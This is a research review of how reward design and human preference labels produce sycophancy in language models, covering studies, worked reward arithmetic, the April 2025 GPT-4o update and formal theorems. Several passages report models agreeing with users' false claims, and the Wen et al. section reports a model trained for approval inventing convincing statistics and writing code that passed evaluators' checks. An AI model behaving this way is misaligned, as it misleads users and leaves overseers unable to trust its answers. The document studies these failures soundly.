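Always agreeing would reduce the model's total number of mistakes, but all 20 remaining mistakes would affect the users who needed correcting. Users also couldn't learn anything from the model's agreement, since everyone would receive it. The model would have little incentive to improve its judgement, because using that judgement would increase its reward only if it were more than 80% accurate.

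If only half the users in the data are right, always agreeing scores 50 and judging still scores 75. A developer can get the same effect without changing the data by rewarding correct verdicts on false claims four times as much. Always agreeing then scores 80 and judging scores 120. The bar for agreeing rises to 0.8, so the model now rejects the claims that look false to it. Both methods make the model more willing to reject than it should be if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible among real users. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. The reverse problem arises when all the users in the data are mistaken, because rejecting everything then gets full marks.

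When every user in the data is right, the rewards for responses to false claims, $b$ and $d$, never apply. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on data of this kind. The problems asked for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others (for 48 and 18 it is 6). In some examples the user asked for the solution, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answer was always right, so every confirmation was a correct agreement, and a person checking each example would have found no sycophancy.

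The model improved at these problems and at calculating remainders, which the procedure for finding common divisors uses. It also confirmed wrong answers more often about greatest common divisors, other mathematics and, to a lesser degree, capital cities and medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. A faulty reward doesn't explain it either, because they used supervised fine-tuning and every target answer was true.

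They then tested several ways of preventing the sycophancy with a small set of examples in which the assistant corrects users about capital cities. Adding the examples to the training data wasn't enough, and giving them enough weight to prevent the sycophancy made the model worse at mathematics. The best compromise was a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on these examples close to its original ones. When they varied the subject of the corrections, only corrections about greatest common divisors protected the model from sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors. The results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of methods is tentative, but the training data seems to need mistaken users in roughly the same subjects as correct ones.

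Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same sycophancy with an adapted version of the data, and tried to prevent it while keeping the data one-sided. They added an instruction to each training prompt saying that the user was correct, and left it out at test time. The idea is that the model learns to agree when told to, and is less likely to learn agreement as a general habit. Most of these instructions made the model confirm fewer wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. But the method is sensitive to wording, and telling the model to "behave as if" the solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but had little effect on agreement, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent the two separately.

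Further training without an answer key may not remove sycophancy once a model has learned it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) repeated the greatest-common-divisor experiment on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained the sycophantic models on their own outputs, using methods that select or revise answers for consistency without labels for truth. A model that always agrees is already very consistent, so these methods may not correct it. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. It rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2 points), so earlier instruction tuning seems to offer some protection. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt also had almost no effect (−0.7 points), and Africa and Mani attribute the increase in sycophancy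 to the selecting and scoring of answers.

### A user who is partly right

Suppose a user makes three claims instead of one: "Colds are bacterial and antibiotics kill bacteria, so antibiotics will clear my cold." The user is right that antibiotics kill bacteria but wrong about the cause and the cure, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses.

A reward with a single verdict has to treat the whole message as one claim, presumably the conclusion. If that conclusion is false, a bare "no" earns full marks, but the user can't tell from it which step was wrong and might decide that antibiotics don't kill bacteria.

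The alternative is to split the message into its three claims and score the answer on each, with +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no verdict.

| Answer | Colds are bacterial (false) | Antibiotics kill bacteria (true) | Antibiotics will clear my cold (false) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's right" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "No" to all three | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| "There are many factors to consider" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
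| "Antibiotics do kill bacteria, but viruses cause colds, so they won't help" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

Blanket rejection beats blanket agreement here only because two of the three claims are false. If two were true, "yes" would score +1 and "no" would score −1. In general, with $T$ true claims and $F$ false ones, judging each claim correctly scores $T+F$, which beats the better blanket answer by twice the smaller of $T$ and $F$. The advantage disappears when the claims are all true or all false, because a blanket answer can then be correct.

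A model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-1$ for giving a verdict and zero for staying silent, so it does best to give one whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong verdict scored $-3$ instead of $-1$, the model would need to be more than 75% sure. Developers can set this penalty to suit the subject, and they would probably want the larger one for medical claims.

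Whoever splits the message into claims has to do it before seeing any answers and use the same list for all of them, or an answer could gain points by adding easy claims. A plain sum also ignores that some claims matter more than others, such as the one about the cure, which the user may act on. The claims aren't independent either. A model that gets the first verdict right will usually get the third right too, because both depend on what causes colds, so the sum counts the same knowledge twice.

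Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how current systems handle claims of this sort. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, labelled true, false or mixed, and turned each into queries ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Another language model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral. On mixed claims, where neutral counted as the right answer, accuracy was between 3.9% and 25.7%. It fell for four of the six models when they reasoned at length before answering, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dropped from 18.5% to 5.0%. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that training reasoning models towards one correct final answer encourages them to agree or disagree rather than stay neutral.

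The figures for mixed claims are probably less informative than they seem, because a neutral reply might separate the true part from the false part or might just be vague. In the table above, the first kind of reply scores +3 and the second scores 0. Rewarding neutrality on mixed claims would therefore reward both.

The results for plainly true and plainly false claims are more informative, especially together. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2%, but lowered it on true claims from 76.8% to 69.8%. Much of that change seems to be the model agreeing less readily with any claim. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on both kinds, from 71.6% to 73.2% on false claims and from 70.4% to 82.8% on true ones, which a change in how readily the model agrees can't produce alone. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge between 26% and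 42% of false claims.

### Claims hidden inside questions

Users often assume a claim without stating it. Someone who asks "Which antibiotic will clear my cold fastest?" assumes that some antibiotic will. A reply that names one implicitly agrees with this false claim, and a grader looking for explicit agreement would miss it.

Questions with false presuppositions are fairly common, although estimates differ. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. In CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the share is about a quarter.

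Models are poor at noticing false presuppositions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 500 ordinary CREPE questions and 500 with false presuppositions, and found they answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to sound premises and 0.84 to false ones. When one question of each kind was compared, the models scored the sound one higher between 43% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

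One remedy is to extract each presupposition in a question and check it before answering, which applies claim-by-claim scoring to the question. Wang and colleagues compared methods of this kind with answering the question directly. Across almost all models and datasets, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. To find out why, the researchers gave the checkers two sets of presuppositions that people had already written out, so the checkers only had to judge whether each one was true. One set came from questions about cancer and the other from simple facts in the database Wikidata.

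| Checker | Cancer: false ones rejected | Cancer: true ones accepted | Wikidata: false ones rejected | Wikidata: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 96% | 15.5% | 92.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |

A checker that rejects 96% of falsehoods is much less impressive if it also rejects most truths. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to a tendency to reject whatever the checker can't prove. Letting Gemini reason first made the problem worse on cancer questions, where it accepted only 21.6% of true presuppositions without documents. Qwen2.5-7B accepted nearly every premise in the CREPE test and rejected nearly every one here. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but the model's threshold for accepting a premise seems to vary widely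 with the task, and it seems to separate true from false poorly in both cases.

How much damage this does depends on how many presuppositions are false. On 100 presuppositions of which 13 are false, the best checker on the Wikidata facts, Gemini with web search, would get about 79 right and 21 wrong. At +1 for each right judgment and −1 for each wrong one, it would score about +57, while accepting everything would score +74. The checker scores higher only when more than about 20% of presuppositions are false. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they weighted their own five-point scores by the 13% estimate. Answering directly was the best method, and explicitly looking for false presuppositions first was the worst on every dataset.

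That doesn't mean models should accept every presupposition. The calculation treats both mistakes as equally serious, which is hard to defend for cancer, and Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine, where people know less. But the calculation does show that using such a checker to compute a reward is dangerous. If the checker marks most true presuppositions as false, claim-by-claim scoring rewards the model for disputing them, and the model learns to contradict people who are right. A developer would need to measure the checker's accuracy separately on true and false claims before training on its verdicts.

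None of these studies trained a model on a claim-by-claim reward. The argument for such a reward is based on the arithmetic, and the evidence so far is mostly about how good the verdicts would be.

### What elaboration has to add

The part-by-part answer about colds should get a higher reward than a plain "no" because its extra words settle claims that the user made. Elaboration can also deserve reward when it gives evidence for a verdict or information the user needs in order to act, such as when to see a doctor about a lingering cold. One test is to delete a sentence and ask whether the user would then know less about whether the claim is true or what to do about it. Repeating the verdict in new words fails this test, and so does adding that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, even though that is true and about antibiotics.

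A reward for elaboration itself is easy to exploit. Suppose a developer adds 0.25 for every true supporting sentence. A wrong "yes" followed by 17 true sentences about the history of antibiotics then scores 3.25, more than the short, fully correct answer. The model would learn to pad all its answers.

Rewarding an answer for the share of its statements that are true removes the incentive to pad it, but the answer can still score well without correcting the user. An answer that consists only of "Antibiotics kill bacteria" is 100% true and corrects neither of the user's mistakes. An answer with 19 true statements and one false one, that antibiotics will clear the cold, scores 95%. Checking an answer's facts is useful, but it doesn't replace checking how the answer handles the user's claims, so the list of things to score has to start from the prompt.

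Partial credit for caution gives a model an incentive to hedge. If a noncommittal remark about a claim earns 0.5 whether the claim is true or false, a firm verdict has a higher expected reward only when the model is over 75% sure. Below that, the model scores best by saying that the matter is complicated. Giving vague remarks the same zero as silence removes most of this incentive. One design that compares answers with and without the user's opinion also includes a separate penalty for hedging.

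Hedged corrections are already common. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements from exam questions into realistic requests, such as a student asking for search terms on a topic, and gave them to seven models in five languages. About 65% of the answers contained some pushback against the false statement, but fewer than half of those said outright that it was wrong. The rest used softer phrases, such as calling it an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all answers, the model both affirmed the statement and pushed back against it, usually in that order. The answers averaged 46.7 lines, of which two or three contained the pushback.

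The same study asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Among English and German speakers, only answers that explicitly called the statement wrong, without affirming it, reliably lowered the ratings. After reading those answers, 46.7% of ratings in English and 43.8% in German described the statement as inaccurate, compared with about 29% in both languages after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly changed the ratings significantly. The Chinese speakers also had more formal education than the other groups, so it isn't clear whether language explains the difference.

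A reward that gives +1 whenever a correction appears somewhere in the answer would therefore credit many corrections that readers miss. It would be better to give credit only when the answer states the verdict plainly and a reader can connect it to the claim. Automatic grading looks feasible. When Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled individual phrases as refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation, its agreement with native speakers ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Chinese results are a reason not to build one style of refutation into the reward for every language.

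The reward shouldn't require a firm verdict when the model is unsure. A model that gives a claim a 45% chance of being true should say that it doesn't know, and rewarding only a firm "false" would train it to overstate its confidence. The model's answer to a neutral question helps to distinguish uncertainty from politeness. If the model firmly rejects a claim when someone simply asks whether it is true, but hedges when a professor mentions the same claim while asking for papers, the hedge isn't due to doubt about the facts. *Pushback in a Haystack* made this comparison and found that most of the models pushed back less, and less explicitly, in the requests than in direct checks. Starting each answer with "Wait a minute" increased the pushback, in some cases to the level of a direct check, but some of the increase came from disputing true statements.

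## Why annotators approve of both kinds of agreement

A reward that pays differently for agreeing with true and false claims needs somebody to know which claims are true. In ordinary preference training nobody has that job except the annotator. The usual account of how this leads to sycophancy has three premises:

1. A label contains only what the annotator can tell about the answers.
2. An annotator who shares the user's mistake, or doesn't check the claim, approves of correct and incorrect agreement alike.
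3. A reward model can separate the two only if its labels separate them or it knows the answer itself.

The evidence suggests that annotators tend to prefer true answers. How much they also favour agreement depends on who they are, what instructions they have and how well written the false answer is. Even if annotators often share or miss users' mistakes, the evidence doesn't show that the reward model learns to approve of agreement almost unconditionally.

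### How much checking is enough

Suppose annotators check a share $v$ of users' claims and always choose correctly when they check. Otherwise they go by how the answers sound, and pick the agreeing one 80% of the time. Each comparison is a mixed pair, with one answer that agrees with the user and one that says the user is wrong. When the user is wrong, agreement wins only unchecked comparisons, a share of $0.8(1-v)$. When the user is right, it also wins every checked one, for a total of $v + 0.8(1-v)$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into score differences:

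| Share checked | Agreement wins, user wrong | Its lead in score | Agreement wins, user right | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +1.39 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 0.3 | 56% | +0.24 | 86% | +1.82 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 | 87.5% | +1.95 |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 90% | +2.20 |

When annotators check 30% of claims ($v=0.3$), the reward model learns to score incorrect agreement above correction, even though annotators who check always choose correctly. It scores correction higher only when $v$ exceeds 0.375. This threshold falls if annotators who don't check are less inclined to pick agreement. If they pick agreement only 60% of the time, checking 17% of claims is enough.

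The labels still contain useful information at $v=0.3$, because annotators prefer the agreeing answer 30 percentage points more often when the user is right. The reward model can use this information only if it can distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong. If it can't, and half of the users are right, the agreeing answer wins 71% of the time overall, and the model scores every agreeing answer about 0.9 higher than the alternative.

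Perfect checking is a generous assumption. If annotators who check are right only 80% of the time, they have to check more than half of all claims before they prefer correction to agreement overall. If their checks are right less than half the time, they will prefer agreement overall even if they check every claim.

### Agreement in existing preference data

Most later work on this question starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text if the user said they liked it, abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", moved their answers towards the user's tentative guesses, and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. All five had learned partly from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues then examined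 that feedback.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views, and a logistic regression then predicted the annotator's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of unseen comparisons correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data. With everything else equal, a single feature changed the probability that annotators would choose an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Annotators were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

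Annotators seem to have rewarded agreement in addition to truthfulness, at least as GPT-4 judged truthfulness. But the agreement feature combines matching a user's beliefs with matching their preferences, and annotators ought to prefer an answer that respects a user's wish for vegetarian recipes. The regression also averages over users who were right and users who were wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated those users by having a language model label the validity of each user's claim. The model also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, it matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. They applied this method to hh-rlhf, to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users submit prompts and vote between two models' answers, and to Community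 Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
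| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is small, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. A good reward also needs a positive figure for valid facts. The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is worrying because voters favoured validation more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid facts. Annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. The invalid moral claims differ from the valid facts in subject as well as validity, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a claim being wrong, but it is evidence against the idea that annotators in general like to see users flattered.

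Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset of mostly valid claims can cause problems. Annotators may reward validation for good reasons, but the model may still learn to agree in general, as Azarbal and colleagues' model did.

### Persuasive errors against corrections

To see how people choose when the user is definitely wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, gave to each being true. Each misconception had three kinds of answer:

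- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction with an explanation
- a paragraph agreeing with the user, which the researchers made as persuasive as they could by prompting a model to deceive, drawing 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest

The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but at the hardest level it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the problem because it compares a polished paragraph with a single sentence, and explanations should score well. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but one based on only about 33 misconceptions.

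Five crowd-workers per misconception then chose between the persuasive falsehood and the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the beliefs, and they were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore measures how well unaided non-experts can tell the correction from the falsehood. It provides little evidence about annotators who can search the web, or about people judging answers to their own claims.

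A reward model can be able to recognise a claim as false and still score agreement with it highly, if its training labels did not favour truthful answers enough. Claude 2, which is closely related to the preference model, gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so it could recognise most of them as false. Sharma and colleagues also made the preference model favour truthful answers more by adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant agrees to provide it. The exchange contained no facts about the misconceptions, so the preference model must already have been able to tell some of the true answers from the false ones.

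### Optimising against the preference model

Preference models sometimes favour sycophantic answers, but Sharma and colleagues found that optimising more strongly for a preference model's scores did not always increase sycophancy. When they used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, sycophantic feedback increased, but the model moved less towards users' wrong guesses and repeated fewer of their mistakes about poems. Sycophantic feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model. Agreement is only one of the qualities that a preference model rewards, and the outcome also depends on the prompts and the starting model.

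In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues started with a model they had prompted to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would still have chosen sycophantic answers for about 25% of them, even with 4,096 answers to choose from. The Claude 2 preference model chose sycophantic answers for about 75%. A truthful answer was therefore available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and the preference model passed it over in about two thirds of those cases.

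Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the annotators' comparisons can't be the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* supports this with evidence from three open model families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models had at least 92% of their later score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These results seriously limit how much the annotators' comparisons can explain, at least for small open models. Human approval may still be partly responsible, because people or existing models also write the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, and they may have the same habits as annotators.

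### Four reasons for picking the wrong answer

A label that favours incorrect agreement looks the same whatever the reason for it, but the remedies differ.

| Reason | What the annotator believes about the claim | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | It is true | A reference answer, or annotators who know the subject |
| Wish to be supportive | It is false or doubtful | Instructions that put truth before tone |
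| Lack of time or expertise | No firm view | More time, access to sources, specialists |
| Persuasive style | No firm view until the answer supplies one | Checking against something other than the answer |

An annotator who wants to be supportive may approve of an answer that agrees with the user despite knowing that the user is wrong, so the label can leave out what the annotator knows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating answers when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. That unwillingness doesn't affect whether a claim is true, so the stronger preference looks more like tact than error, although closed-minded users may also make different kinds of claims.

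Annotators may give some labels without holding any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey-like questions without having a view, or make one up from whatever cues are at hand. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were judging harm, not facts, but an annotator with no idea whether a claim is true is in a similar position, and the user's confident statement is an obvious cue.

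Collecting more votes reduces the errors from some of these causes and increases the errors from others. If each of five annotators has an independent 60% chance of choosing the correction, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority chooses the correction only 32% of the time.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

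Persuasive style differs from the other causes because training can increase it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect without asking any model to deceive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned a bonus for being right.

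Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed:

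| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in no less effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

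These prompts contained no claim by the user, so the experiment didn't test sycophancy directly. If the figures also held for users' false claims, they would suggest that more checking isn't enough. Evaluators who accept 65% of wrong answers after checking would prefer incorrect agreement in at least 65% of comparisons in the earlier example, whatever the value of $v$.

The figures above are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a paper listed for ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments behind these figures. They concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that these bugs may largely explain a significant portion of the results. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that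 training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the percentages shouldn't serve as estimates of the size of the effect until someone reproduces them with working code.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, an increase of 48% over the baseline. In a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. Approval and misleading answers rose together, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study, but this is not a replication because it measured misleading language rather than whether people accepted wrong answers.

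### When the person who asked also judges

A user who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will probably like an answer that confirms it, and many systems let that same user rate the answer. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling, and conjecture that it makes rewards and trained models more sycophantic than labelling by independent people does. They distinguish an annotator who supports the user out of kindness from one who prefers answers that match the annotator's own beliefs. When the user is the annotator, the annotator's beliefs and the user's are the same.

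A made-up example shows when it should matter who does the labelling. Suppose people who share a misconception prefer the answer that agrees with it over a correction 90% of the time, and everybody else does so 30% of the time. If the users who state the misconception do the labelling, agreement wins 90% of comparisons. If independent annotators do it and 20% of them share the misconception, agreement wins only 42%, so the correction wins most comparisons. If 60% of them share it, agreement wins 66%. Independent annotators would therefore favor the correction only when few of them share the misconception.

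Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. Shapira and colleagues' experiments used existing reward models, and Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions used only independent judges, with no group judging answers to their own prompts for comparison. The closest evidence, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets, is mixed. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and showed by far the strongest preference for validating invalid moral claims. But the crowd-workers behind hh-rlhf also chose between answers to their own messages, and their preference for validating such claims was only +3.4. Those workers were playing the part of users, so they may not have believed everything they typed. The two groups also had different instructions, wrote different prompts and compared different models. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to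 the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger, then train a separate reward model on each set of choices.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

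The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rater is normally the person who wrote the prompt, and may never see an answer that corrects them to compare with the one that agrees. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much of the shift came from the ratings.

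OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision wrong.

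OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try some models with volunteers first. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should penalise agreement that users come to regret, but a user who never learns that Australia's capital is Canberra has no reason to become dissatisfied.

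## How approval of agreement reaches the trained model

Researchers suspected preference training of causing sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) showed that dialogue models echo users' stated views, and later papers often cite it for the finding that larger models do so more. But sycophancy after training on approval could come from the annotators' choices, the reward model or the optimisation that follows. Shapira and colleagues separate these steps in five theorems. They give conditions under which a preference for agreement in the comparisons makes a model agree with more false claims, and conditions under which the same kind of training makes it agree with fewer.

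### Mixed pairs and the reward tilt

When a user claims that Sydney is Australia's capital, each answer the model might give either agrees with the user or corrects them. The reward tilt on this prompt is the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the correcting ones. If the tilt is positive, the reward model gives higher scores, on average, to answers that confirm the mistake than to answers that correct it.

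When annotators compare two answers that both agree with a claim, or two that both correct it, their choice shows which answer reads better, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, can determine how the two kinds score relative to each other. If a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, 42% of random pairs of its answers are mixed. If it agrees 1% of the time, only 2% are, so annotators have few chances to introduce or remove a bias on that prompt.

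In each mixed pair, the Bradley-Terry score difference is the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Theorem 4 states that the reward tilt is positive exactly when the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs is positive, and the proof shows that the tilt equals this average. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and annotators whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

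The average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the one the overall win rate would imply. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are well written and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 52% of all comparisons, but the tilt is negative because the heavy defeats pull its average log-odds down to −0.28.

Real choices never fit the formula exactly, because no single set of scores can reproduce every pattern of preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers where the average log-odds are +0.32 but the best-fitting scores have a tilt of −0.07. Theorem 5 limits how far the two can diverge. Let ε be the average error in the fitted win rates on mixed pairs, and suppose that all true and fitted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

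$$\text{reward tilt} \;\ge\; \text{average log-odds} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If win rates lie between 10% and 90%, an average of 0.24 guarantees a positive tilt only when the fitted rates are off by less than about 2 percentage points. With an average of 1.39, which corresponds to winning 80% of comparisons, the guarantee holds for errors of up to about 12 points. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for strong biases.

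The relevant bias is a preference for agreeing with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Annotators could favour agreement both with a user who exaggerates a drug's dangers and with one who denies them. A dataset with balanced opinions on every topic can therefore still teach a reward model to score agreement highly.

### From the tilt to the model's behaviour

Exact training reweights the starting model's answers by a multiplier, $e^{\beta r}$. Theorem 1 gives the resulting change in any behaviour as a covariance, a measure of how strongly the behaviour and the multiplier go together in the starting model's answers. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with the user, the theorem simplifies to

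$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training, $p'$ is the share afterwards, and $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the average multipliers of the two kinds of answer. The denominator is always positive, so incorrect agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average multiplier. Roughly, this happens when they are over-represented among the high-scoring answers.

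Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, where β is small. The multiplier is then close to $1 + \beta r$, so comparing average multipliers amounts to comparing average scores, and the sign of the reward tilt determines the direction of change. Theorems 2 and 4 together connect the annotators' choices on mixed pairs to the trained model's behaviour.

The effect can be large, as in the earlier example of annotators who check only some claims and otherwise pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time. Suppose the starting model agrees with false claims 30% of the time, β is 5, and scores are constant within each kind of answer. Training then multiplies the starting odds of agreement, 3 to 7, by the fifth power of the annotators' odds of picking the agreeing answer.

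| Share of claims checked | Agreement wins when the user is wrong | Reward tilt | Model agrees with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +1.39 | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 56% | +0.24 | 59% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 5% |

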